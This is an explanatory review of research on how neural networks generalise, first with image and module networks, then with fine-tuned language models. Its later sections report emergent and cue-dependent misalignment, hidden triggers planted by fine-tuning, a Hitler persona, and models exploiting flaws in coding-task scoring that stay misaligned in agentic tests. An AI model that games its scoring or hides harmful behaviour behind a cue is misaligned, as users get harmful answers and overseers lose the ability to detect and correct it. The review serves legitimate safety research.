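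More pictures of the same combinations did not solve the problem. In one test with n = 3 and k = 1, Uselis and colleagues used up to 30,000 pictures from two collections and up to 120,000 from two others, but accuracy on new combinations stayed 60 to 80 per cent lower than on familiar ones. This test is weak evidence because, with k = 1, every red object might be a circle and every circle red, so the network could not learn from any number of pictures which label refers to colour and which to shape. A repeat with k = 2, on photographs of real objects, is better evidence, and extra pictures of the same combinations did not help there either.

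Training on more combinations improved accuracy on new ones. On coloured digits with ten values for each property, accuracy rose from 66.0 per cent with k = 4 to 95.1 per cent with k = 8, although both networks trained on 60,000 pictures. Accuracy also rose when n increased and k stayed the same, even though the training pictures then covered a smaller share of the grid.

To see what had changed inside the networks, the researchers examined their features, the numbers that a network computes from a picture just before it gives its answer. They trained a new classifier on these features, using pictures of all the combinations, to test whether the features contained the necessary information at all. They found three phases:

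| Share of combinations in training | What the features contain | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | Too little information for the new classifier to reach 80% accuracy | No better than chance |
| About 25% to 75% | Enough information for the new classifier to name both properties | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | The same information, with separate contributions from each property | Above 90% in most collections |

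In the middle phase, the network represents both properties, but how it represents shape still depends on colour. A classifier trained on only some of the combinations therefore misclassifies others.

Uselis and colleagues deliberately gave the networks favourable conditions, so the failures are more convincing than the successes. For example, they kept whichever version of each network did best on the test combinations, which nobody could do in practice.

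### Features that add up

In the third phase, the features are close to additive, meaning that each picture's features are the sum of a contribution from its colour and a contribution from its shape. Suppose a network computes two numbers for each picture:

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (2, 2) | (3, 5) |
| Blue | (5, 1) | ? |

For red objects, changing a circle to a square adds (1, 3). If the features are additive, the same change has the same effect on blue objects, so a blue square must be at (5, 1) + (1, 3) = (6, 4). Three corners of the grid therefore determine the fourth. The logarithms of the egg times follow the same rule, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition.

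Uselis and colleagues prove that if features are exactly additive, k = 2 is enough to train a classifier that gets every unseen combination right, however large the grid. The idea of the proof is to apply the fourth-corner rule repeatedly. With the four colours and four shapes above, it works like this:

1. Average the features over the training pictures of each combination. If other properties, such as position and background, are equally varied in every combination, they affect all the averages equally.
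2. Compare red circles with red squares to find how circles differ from squares. Green objects then show how squares differ from triangles, and blue objects how triangles differ from stars. Adding these steps gives the difference between any two shapes, and the columns of the grid give the differences between colours in the same way.
3. Use these differences to calculate the features of each unseen combination. For a green circle, start from the average green square and subtract the change from circle to square.
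4. Fit a classifier to the features of all 16 combinations.

The last step also requires that no colour's or shape's contribution is a mixture of the others, so each picture needs at least 2n − 1 features. The layout of the training combinations matters as well as their number. Suppose red and green objects are always circles or squares, while blue and yellow ones are always triangles or stars. Each value still appears in two combinations, but no colour appears with both a circle and a triangle, so the training combinations don't determine how circles and triangles differ. The proof avoids this problem by using a layout that links all the values in a single chain.

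The theorem shows how little data a classifier needs once the features are additive, but not how a network can acquire such features. In the experiments, networks had to train on more than three-quarters of the combinations before their features became strongly additive, which left few combinations to predict.

A network might instead acquire additive features from earlier training on many images. Uselis and colleagues tested this with several pretrained networks, including CLIP, trained on images with captions, and versions of DINO, trained on images without labels. When they calculated the unseen combinations from k = 2 as in the proof, the best network for each collection identified some properties with over 90 per cent accuracy. CLIP did best on colour and the second version of DINO on properties related to shape, but no network was perfect.

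They also trained more flexible classifiers on the pretrained networks' features. The table shows percentage accuracy on unseen combinations in a set of abstract shapes that the researchers drew for the purpose.

| Pretrained network | 25% of combinations seen | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on labelled photographs | 55 | 65 | 75 | 82 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 version | 67 | 80 | 88 | 92 |
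| DINO, large transformer version | 70 | 83 | 91 | 95 |
| CLIP, large transformer version | 64 | 74 | 79 | 84 |

Pretraining helped but did not replace variety. All these networks did better than one trained from scratch, but each still improved as the classifier saw more combinations.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that, under certain conditions, a network cannot succeed without additive features. In their proof, each property has two values, and a linear classifier learns from the features by a standard method. The classifier must name every combination correctly, and its probabilities for each picture must stay the same, whichever permitted set of combinations it learns from. The features must then be additive, and changes to different properties must shift them in directions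 at right angles to each other. In the example above, changing the shape adds (1, 3) and changing the colour adds (3, −1), which are at right angles because 1 × 3 + 3 × (−1) = 0.

The requirement of identical probabilities is strong, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. A network can give the right answers without meeting it. Still, the researchers find partly additive features in CLIP, DINO and a third family of networks, SigLIP, and the features are more additive in networks that do better on unseen combinations.

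### Whether scale is enough

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that ordinary networks learn to handle new combinations if they and their training data are large enough. In their main experiments, each task combines a few modules from a larger set. Each module is a table of weights, and adding the chosen tables together produces a small network that turns inputs into outputs. The network under study receives an input and a description of the combination, and has to predict the small network's output.

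There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and 8,008 ways to choose six. A network that memorised every combination would need room for all of them, whereas one that learned the modules would need room for only 16. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network of the second kind exists and that its size need only grow in proportion to the number of modules, but not that training will produce one. In the experiments, however, larger networks did better on unseen combinations, and the number of training combinations they needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible combinations.

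The two 2025 papers mean different things by more data, so they do not really conflict. Uselis and colleagues mean more pictures of the same combinations, while Redhardt and colleagues mean more combinations. Both find that more combinations help. The image networks needed most of the grid and the module networks could manage with a small share, but these shares are not directly comparable. Uselis and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with n when k stayed the same, so the share of combinations is not what matters most. Redhardt and colleagues also gave their networks a full description of the task, whereas an image network has to extract the relevant properties from the pixels.

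Redhardt and colleagues also show that scale does not make up for gaps in the training data. Their networks did badly if some module never appeared in training, or if the modules formed separate groups that never mixed, as when circles and squares are always red or green. In both cases, the theoretical reason is that different sets of modules can produce identical training data but give different answers for the missing combinations. Overrepresenting a few modules did no harm, but accuracy fell when a few modules were rare.

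### Training on a narrow or wide range of tasks

In the experiments described so far, training included every colour, shape or module, and only the combinations were new in testing. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a whole region of tasks out of training. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, to learn a rule from examples in their input. Each rule multiplies ten numbers by ten hidden weights and adds up the products. The network receives up to 50 sets of ten numbers, along with the sums for the earlier sets, and predicts the next sum.

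If the squares of the weights add up to 1, each rule corresponds to an arrow from the centre of a sphere to a point on its surface. With ten weights, the sphere is in ten-dimensional space. The training rules all lie in a cap, the part of the surface within a chosen angle of a fixed direction. Goddard and colleagues trained twelve networks on caps from 15° to 180°, where 180° covers the whole sphere, and tested each network on rules from all over the sphere.

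Below about 120°, the networks made good predictions inside the cap and worse ones outside it. Above 120°, their predictions were about equally good everywhere, including on the side of the sphere opposite the cap's centre. Adding noise to the results raised the threshold to about 135°.

A cap of 120° contains 75 per cent of all possible rules with three weights, and 94 per cent with ten. But the rule opposite the cap's centre is still 60° from the nearest training rule, so the networks were not just copying close neighbours. The threshold stayed near 120° for three and ten weights, which suggests that it depends on the angle rather than the share of rules covered. Making the network deeper did not change the threshold.

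The ideal learner for the training tasks would fail outside the cap. Such a learner starts with a probability for every rule and updates it by Bayes' rule after each example. It gives rules outside the cap a probability of zero because they never occur in training, and updating multiplies that zero by another number, so it stays zero. At best, the learner settles on the training rule that fits the examples most closely.

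With two weights, for example, each rule can be represented as a compass direction. Suppose training covers the northern half of the compass and the true rule points south-east. After many slightly noisy examples, the ideal learner settles on due east. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, its mean squared error stays at about 0.59 (excluding noise), compared with 1 for always guessing zero.

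The transformers did better outside the cap because they had not become this ideal learner. Above the threshold, they were about as accurate as least squares, a standard method that chooses the weights that minimise squared error on the examples and treats all directions alike. Goddard and colleagues do not establish which starting probabilities would reproduce the transformers' behaviour.

Specialising still helps when examples are scarce. Least squares needs ten examples to determine ten weights, but a network trained on a 15° cap can start with the centre of the cap as its guess for the rule. If the rule is inside the cap, this guess has a mean squared error of at most 0.07 before the network sees any examples. In the experiments, networks trained on narrow caps beat least squares when given a few examples from their own cap, although the 15° network did worse than least squares when given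 many. Similarly, the eight-minute rule gives a coastal cook a good first egg, while a method that worked at any altitude would need a few test eggs.

These experiments have recognisability built in, because the examples in the input reveal the rule. This makes the relation between the whole input and the right answer the same for every rule, so moving outside the cap is a covariate shift. Goddard and colleagues cite work by other teams in which transformers trained on varied tasks still largely failed after a concept shift.

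The number of distinct rules matters too. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more networks on between 4 and 2,048 rules from caps of different sizes. Networks trained on too few rules could predict only for those rules. Networks trained on many rules from a narrow cap could also handle new rules from the same cap, and those trained on many rules from a wide cap could handle rules from anywhere on the sphere.

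### Memorising and generalising

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, study why a network trained on few tasks memorises them while one trained on many learns a general method. In one of their three settings, the network sees a sequence of coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next. It can memorise the training urns and infer which one the balls came from, or estimate the mix of colours directly from the sequence.

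Suppose there are two training urns, with 20 and 80 per cent red balls. After four red balls out of five, a memoriser assigns nearly all its probability to the second urn and gives a 79 per cent chance of red. A generaliser that starts by treating every mix as equally likely gives only 71 per cent, so the memoriser is closer to the truth if the urn is the second one. But if a new urn produces 60 red balls out of 100, the generaliser gives 60 per cent and the memoriser still gives 80.

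Wurgaft and colleagues propose that training weighs accuracy against simplicity:

log(odds of memorising) = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training sequences, and ΔC is how much more complicated memorising is, estimated by compressing the code and data each method needs. The constants γ and α, with α between 0 and 1, determine how quickly the evidence from training builds up. Early in training N is small, so the network uses the simpler method. Later, the first term can exceed the second, and the network switches to memorising. This explains a puzzling earlier finding that a network can learn to handle new tasks and then lose the ability if training continues.

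The switch to memorising happens when the two terms are equal:

N = (ΔC / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

With more training tasks, a memoriser has more to store, so ΔC rises. Its advantage ΔL also shrinks, because a long list of urns resembles the full range of possible urns. Both changes delay the switch, and with enough tasks it may never happen. If α is 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔC to ΔL makes the switch happen four times as late.

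This account fits the experiments well. With only three fitted constants, the third of which sets how heavily complexity counts, the formula predicted the networks' outputs with an average R² of 0.97 (1 is a perfect fit) on tasks similar to those of Goddard and colleagues. It also correctly predicted that the time before the switch grows faster than the number of tasks. But two methods explained nearly everything the networks did in all three settings, and more complicated problems may require more than two. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted the formula to sequences from the training tasks and have not yet extended it to new ones.

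They found that wider networks memorise more, whereas Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks generalise better. The number of tasks probably explains the difference. Extra capacity makes it easier to memorise a short list of tasks, but the list in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments was usually too long to memorise.

A similar trade-off might explain the 120° threshold. A specialist has to learn where its cap ends, which helps little once the cap covers most of the sphere. With ten weights, a 120° cap excludes only 6 per cent of the possible rules. But with three weights it excludes 25 per cent, and the threshold is about the same, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

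### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also predict well in many new situations without learning the simple law behind them. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton then explained the ellipses with a law of gravity: the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also covers cases that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as a rocket firing its engine.

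Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which of these a network learns. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, using the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system. If the network had been relying on Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. In a larger test, the researchers had the network predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional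 to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and did not depend on distance.

A much simpler program passed the same test. It received the true masses, positions and velocities, and predicted each force from the two most similar cases it had seen. The formula search found Newton's law from the program's predictions in all five samples. A learner with the right description of each solar system could therefore do the task.

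The comparison slightly disadvantages the network, because it never received the masses. A planet's path barely depends on its own mass, so the network could not have inferred that mass from the path. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the network two true forces from every test system. In the test on our own solar system, they also rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass did not matter, and the network still failed. It failed again after training on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the paths.

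Networks trained on the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. They nearly always chose legal moves, but when trained on new tasks, they tended to treat different boards with the same legal moves alike. The original task requires only identifying legal moves, so training did little to make the networks track anything else about the board.

A transformer first trained on Othello moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time on a new task, deciding which player had more pieces on the board, compared with 75.4 per cent for one without that training. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks whose predictions depended more on the actual board did better on such tasks. A network can therefore transfer part of what it has learned without having learned the full structure of the domain it was trained on.

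The failure with gravity may come from the design of the network. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an unrelated random code, so at the start of training neighbouring positions had no more in common than distant ones. The trained network had learned only a rough map of space, which makes it hard to calculate distances and therefore forces. In a simpler test with one coordinate, Liu and colleagues estimated how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins and the amount of data. By their formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

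They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the positions in its training input so that small errors would not build up. With these two changes, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

The reason is that a planet's next position depends only on its last two, if the time between them is short and the strength of the sun's gravity is known:

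next position ≈ current position + last step + acceleration × (time interval)²

Without gravity, the planet would repeat its last step. Gravity adds the final term, which is proportional to the force. A network given a long stretch of the orbit can continue the curve without calculating this term, but one given only the last two positions has too little of the curve to do this.

This is good evidence that a transformer can learn the law, but the researchers made it easier to find. They chose the short input because they knew that gravity depends only on the present state. Their simplified orbits also all have the same sun, so the network did not have to infer its mass, which varied tenfold in the simulations of Vafa and colleagues. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a network needs a preference for the right kind of rule, and much of that preference came here from researchers who already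 knew the rule.

### How artificial worlds differ from real ones

Applying these thresholds elsewhere requires knowing what is missing from the training data. Uselis and colleagues can say that a network has seen 75 per cent of the combinations because they drew up the full list, but nobody has such a list for photographs of city streets. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the process behind real data is mostly unknown, so it remains an open question which training data would be varied enough. Goddard and colleagues can measure the angle between two of their rules, but note that it is less clear how to measure similarity between other kinds of task.

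The researchers also made their worlds separable. A drawing program can fill any shape with any colour, but in real images the shade depends on the object: red hair is a different red from a brick. When a combination is missing from real data, there is also a reason for it. Uselis and colleagues found that most pairs of nouns and adjectives never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. One of their examples of a rare pair is "melted apple". Apples don't melt, so a network that has learned how melted butter looks has little information about how a melted apple should look, and it is not clear what the right picture would be.

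In the orbit experiments, the researchers also knew the correct law in advance. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only compare a network with a law someone has already proposed. It could not show whether a network trained on economic data, for example, had found a correct law no economist has thought of.

Redhardt and colleagues found some evidence that the results extend to larger systems. They asked four image generators for unusual combinations, such as a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt. They measured how well a simple classifier could identify the requested parts from each generator's internal activity, and used another model to judge the pictures. Across 27 types of request, the generators succeeded more often when the parts were easier to identify. This relationship accounted for 49 to 76 per cent of the variation in success, depending on the generator.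 But the researchers did not control what the generators had trained on. Requests with many unfamiliar parts may be harder both to represent and to draw, in which case clearer internal representations would not cause better pictures.

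## Experiments with fine-tuned language models

A large language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before an experiment begins, unlike a network that starts from random weights and learns only from its training tasks. Its developers have usually also trained it to be helpful and harmless. Researchers can then train it further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. If they teach it a behaviour in one situation and ask it questions about others, they can find out what determines where the behaviour appears.

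In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where a misaligned answer is one that conflicts with human values. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way. The misalignment also depended on the situation. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20 to 65 per cent when the prompts evoked coding.

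### Harmful answers that depend on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues next studied models whose training examples were mostly harmless. They generated 3,000 recipes for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 ordinary recipes for other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, then asked the models eight open questions, each in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea. The table gives the results on three of these questions for GPT-4o fine-tuned on the mixture with 20 per cent poisonous recipes.

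| Subject of the question | Misaligned answers | Sea-themed version | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | 0% | Making money quickly in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | Historical guests for a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |
| Boredom on a road trip | 0% | Boredom on a fishing trip | 8.7% |

The rates are low, and the researchers picked these three questions as examples, but none of the ordinary questions produced a misaligned answer in any of the mixtures. Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment, because the harmful answers appear only when the prompt contains a cue from the training data.

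*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model with publicly available weights. The model gave misaligned answers to 5.4 per cent of ordinary questions and 17.8 per cent of questions with a sea theme. A sentence about cooking raised the rate further, to 25.3 per cent, although four-fifths of the recipes in training were harmless. This model apparently did not distinguish fish from other food very well.

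The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with harmless conversations and tested the models with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code. When 20 per cent of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in 22.3 per cent of cases with this instruction, and GPT-4.1 did so in 31.2 per cent. Without the instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. Diluting the insecure code made the models look safe on the standard questions, but it changed their answers in the Python format much less. GPT-4o's rate in that format rose only to 25.0 per cent with 90 per cent insecure code.

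Training on harmless data worked better when it came after the training on insecure code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Its rate of misaligned answers in the code-like format fell to 0.41 per cent, which was still about ten times the rate without the format.

A tester who doesn't know what was in the training data would have trouble guessing the cues. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 harmless examples. They also used inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts include an instruction that accounts for the unwanted behaviour. Developers hope the model will then show the behaviour only when it receives that instruction. In this experiment, the instruction was "When roleplaying,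 adopt an unexpected character".

Seven of the ten trained models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1 per cent of their answers without such an instruction, but nearly always did with it. Many also did so at substantial rates after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The models had learned to respond partly to the instruction's wording rather than its meaning. In Edmonds's terms, their heuristic did not match the regularity the researchers intended.

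Cues can also work through their meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports an experiment on a model fine-tuned on risky advice. Telling the model it was in "quarantine mode", which resembled its training prompt, raised its rate of misaligned answers on other subjects from 17 to 37 per cent. Similar phrases about a sandbox or a simulation also raised the rate. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 2 per cent with or without these phrases.

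### Why dilution leaves the cue in place

A simplified calculation shows how a model can learn to tell the two situations apart. Suppose it only has to predict whether each training answer is harmful. If all of them are, it can always predict "harmful" and gains nothing by looking at the prompt. Now suppose that 20 per cent of the answers are harmful, all of them to requests for code, and the rest are harmless answers to ordinary questions. A model that ignores the prompt can do no better than give every answer a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. Its average error, measured in bits, is then

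−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72

A model can reduce this error to zero by checking whether the prompt looks like a coding task, so training favours using that cue. But the mixture contains no harmless answers to code-like prompts, so it does not train the model to answer them harmlessly.

Mai and Kaczér describe the cue as a spurious feature. They divide a prompt into the situation the user describes and the request that follows. In training data made up of bad security advice, both the situation and the request concern security, so either one predicts a bad answer. The cook who always used the big pot for long boiling times had the same trouble telling whether the pot or the boiling time made the yolks firm.

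Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice mixed with harmless examples. To make the harmless examples, they took ordinary questions with good answers and put a sentence from the bad-advice prompts in front of each question. One example mentions security alerts on a laptop and then asks for a film character's Instagram account. There were 20 per cent as many harmless examples as bad-advice examples. After training, they asked the model standard questions, each preceded by a sentence about security, law or medicine. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

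| Harmless examples added in training | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Ordinary questions | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half as many questions, each used twice | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| The same, with a sentence from everyday chat before the second copy | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| The same, with a sentence from the bad-advice prompts before the second copy | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

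Without a cue, ordinary harmless examples had already reduced misaligned answers from 34–38 per cent to 2–6 per cent, so a test that used only the standard questions would have missed most of the remaining problem. With the borrowed sentences, the models still gave bad advice over 90 per cent of the time when someone asked for advice on the subject. The models had still learned the behaviour, and the added examples changed where it appeared.

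Sentences from everyday chat worked surprisingly well, even though they were unrelated to the subject of the bad advice. The model probably learned from them to base its answer on the request, whatever the user mentioned beforehand. Most of the remaining misaligned answers were bad advice about the subject of the cue sentence, which is close to what the model had learned to give.

A model can learn to link misalignment to a cue even when its fine-tuning data contains no harmless examples. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models only on bad medical advice. Every training prompt included an instruction to put the answer between two tags. The models then gave misaligned answers to between 12.2 and 22.8 per cent of unrelated questions that included the instruction, but to at most 1 per cent of those without it. Adding harmless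 medical examples to the training data made little difference to either figure.

One possible explanation is that the models had already learned to give harmless answers before fine-tuning. They would then need to change their behaviour only for prompts that contained the new instruction, which was easy to detect because it was the same every time. The separation was weaker for bad financial advice, where 6 to 16 per cent of answers to prompts without the instruction were misaligned. Saxena suggests this is because ideas such as risk and return come up in many other subjects.

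A small number of clean examples can limit the spread of an unwanted behaviour if they cover enough situations. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied training sets in which 95 per cent of the answers combined a wanted and an unwanted behaviour, such as writing in French and writing in capitals. They used inoculation prompts for these answers and paired the clean 5 per cent with a variety of other prompts, repeating the clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training. In all six of their tests, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it than when every example had the inoculation prompt. It spread much more when the researchers mixed some bad answers in with the clean ones, but putting clean answers under the inoculation prompt did little harm.

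### Good advice in the wrong situation

The opposite error can occur even when every training answer is appropriate. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on advice that was right in one situation and tested them in another where similar advice would be wrong. For example, researchers should often keep their data so that others can check their results, but a company that keeps its app users' personal data may violate their privacy. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

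| Subject in training | Subject in the test | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of women and men | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion. It was mostly confined to the matching subject. Training on animal breeding, for example, had a large effect on answers about gender equality but much smaller effects on answers about the other subjects. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, at most 2 per cent of answers were misaligned. Checking the training data would not have revealed the problem either, because the researchers had already removed the few examples a judge considered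 misaligned.

The test questions were designed to resemble the training questions, so the models might have reacted only to familiar words. To check this, Bakman and colleagues had another model reword the privacy questions as thoroughly as possible. Misaligned answers became less common but stayed well above their level before fine-tuning, so shared wording explains only part of the effect.

Bakman and colleagues also looked for the problem in Dolly, an existing collection of instructions and answers. They selected 391 examples in which someone chooses between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. When asked which groups of job applicants to avoid, models trained on these examples gave more misaligned answers than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples. This shows that ordinary data can contain examples that lead to context confusion. The researchers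 chose the examples and wrote test questions to match them, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the problem arises.

### How similar questions change together

A language model converts each question into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, and calculates an answer from it. Before fine-tuning, Bakman and colleagues' models represented the training questions and the matching test questions in very similar ways. Fine-tuning then shifted both sets of representations in similar directions.

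A much simpler model shows why this might happen. Each question is three numbers, and the response is their weighted sum. A response of 1 means "keep the data" and 0 means no such advice. The weights start at zero, and training gradually adjusts them to reduce the squared error.

| Question about | Representation | Response after training on research questions | Response after adding privacy questions |
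|---|---|---|---|
| Research data | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Users' data | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0 |
| General safety | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Training on research questions alone produces the weights 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The response to the privacy question is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, even though training did not include that question. Adding the general safety question, whose correct response is 0, does not change the weights because the model already answers it correctly. Adding the privacy question, whose correct response is also 0, changes the weights to 20/7, −15/7 and 0. The model now uses the small difference between research data and users' data.

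The real models behaved similarly. Bakman and colleagues added 500 to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples about research data, but this did not reliably reduce the privacy failures. Adding 50 good answers to privacy questions brought the failures down to about their original rate.

Good examples also helped when they appeared only in the prompt, where 2 to 32 of them nearly eliminated the failures in most cases through in-context learning. The fine-tuned models could therefore still tell the situations apart. A general instruction to pay attention to context was much less reliable. It reduced privacy failures by up to 6 percentage points but sometimes made the other two problems worse. Both remedies that worked require knowing which situation is at risk.

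To test whether the similarity causes the confusion, Bakman and colleagues made the two sets of representations less similar during fine-tuning. This substantially reduced misaligned answers in most cases. However, the models also learned the training answers less well. Their average prediction error on those answers fell from 3.99 to 1.32, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 0.94. Weaker learning may therefore account for some of the reduction in misaligned answers.

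In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in larger models trained on insecure code or risky financial advice. The more a test question's representation overlapped with those of the training questions, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted both. This is a correlation, but it suggests the account may also apply to emergent misalignment.

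### Contexts that are too narrow or too broad

A model can apply what it learned in too few situations, like a cook who trusts the sea-level rule only in the kitchen where they learned it, or in too many, like a cook who also uses it in the mountains. The models trained on fish recipes made the first mistake. Developers want harmless answers everywhere, but these models gave them less reliably when the sea was mentioned. The models of Bakman and colleagues made the second mistake. The advice to keep data belongs in research, but they also applied it elsewhere.

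Whether a model has learned too narrow or too broad a context depends on the behaviour in question. The fish-recipe models learned too narrow a context for harmless answers and too broad a context for harmful ones, which spread from recipes to career advice. A model that relies on the wrong cue will often make both mistakes.

In both cases, the training data lacked examples from just across the boundary. The missing examples were harmless answers to questions about the sea for the fish-recipe models, and good answers about users' privacy for the research-data models. No amount of general safety data supplies these. Networks trained from scratch similarly needed new combinations, not more pictures of familiar ones.

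Such gaps arise easily in practice because developers combine training data from many separate collections. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several odd behaviours of Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to particular collections. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, 85 per cent of them in a single set of coding problems. Tülu 3 sometimes responds to such formal language by writing code that nobody asked for.

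Another collection includes about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and answers that correct it. Tülu 3 learned to deny true premises too, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues retrained the model with either fewer false-premise questions or additional similar questions with true premises, it denied fewer true facts and still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false premises. Because changing the data changed the behaviour, this is good evidence that the imbalance between false-premise and true-premise questions caused the problem.

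Cues of this kind can also distort tests of ability. Murray and colleagues took the logic questions from a standard test, many of which require several steps of reasoning, and rewrote them in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction training exercises, which usually have short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70 per cent shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14 per cent. The rewriting had very little effect on Qwen2-7B, which had not trained on those exercises.

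More advanced models had similar problems. When asked whether 5 + 8 is 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Murray and colleagues found such cases with a program that searches for prompts likely to cause a chosen type of failure, so their results do not show how often users would see such failures. They also could not examine these models' training data, so the link to uneven data is less certain than for Tülu 3.

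### Chat and agentic tasks

Language models increasingly carry out agentic tasks, such as running programs or sending messages, instead of only answering questions. A model that behaves well in conversation may not behave well as an agent.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this in a realistic version of the training that Anthropic uses for its Claude models. Their models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of programming tasks and became misaligned more generally. The researchers then trained them on human preferences using chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that the misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some agentic tests. Again, the models had learned to behave well in too narrow a range of contexts. This result is especially important because the training was much closer to commercial practice than fine-tuning on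 poisonous recipes.

Question-based tests can also miss differences between agents. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on different records of agents using software tools. The models' scores on four standard tests of safety and truthfulness fell by similar amounts, but their behaviour as agents differed clearly.

However, good behaviour learned in agentic tasks may last there, even though behaviour learned in chat does not always carry over. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, where even a legitimate request could lead to harm. The researchers trained the models first for safety and then for helpfulness alone. They expected the second stage to undo most of the safety gains, as earlier studies of chat had found, but 84 per cent of the gains remained.

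Whether an action is harmful often depends on whether the user authorised it, and *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that this information is missing from the text the model receives. Deleting a folder, for example, is helpful if the user owns it and wants it gone, but harmful if it belongs to a colleague. If the prompt is the same in both cases, recognisability fails completely, and no training can teach the model to tell them apart.

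The paper concludes that software outside the model should limit what the model can do. That is sensible where the information is missing, but too strong as a general claim, because developers can often state the permissions in the prompt and a model can ask the user before it acts. Training could then help the model use the information or notice that it needs more.

### Judges, invented data and older models

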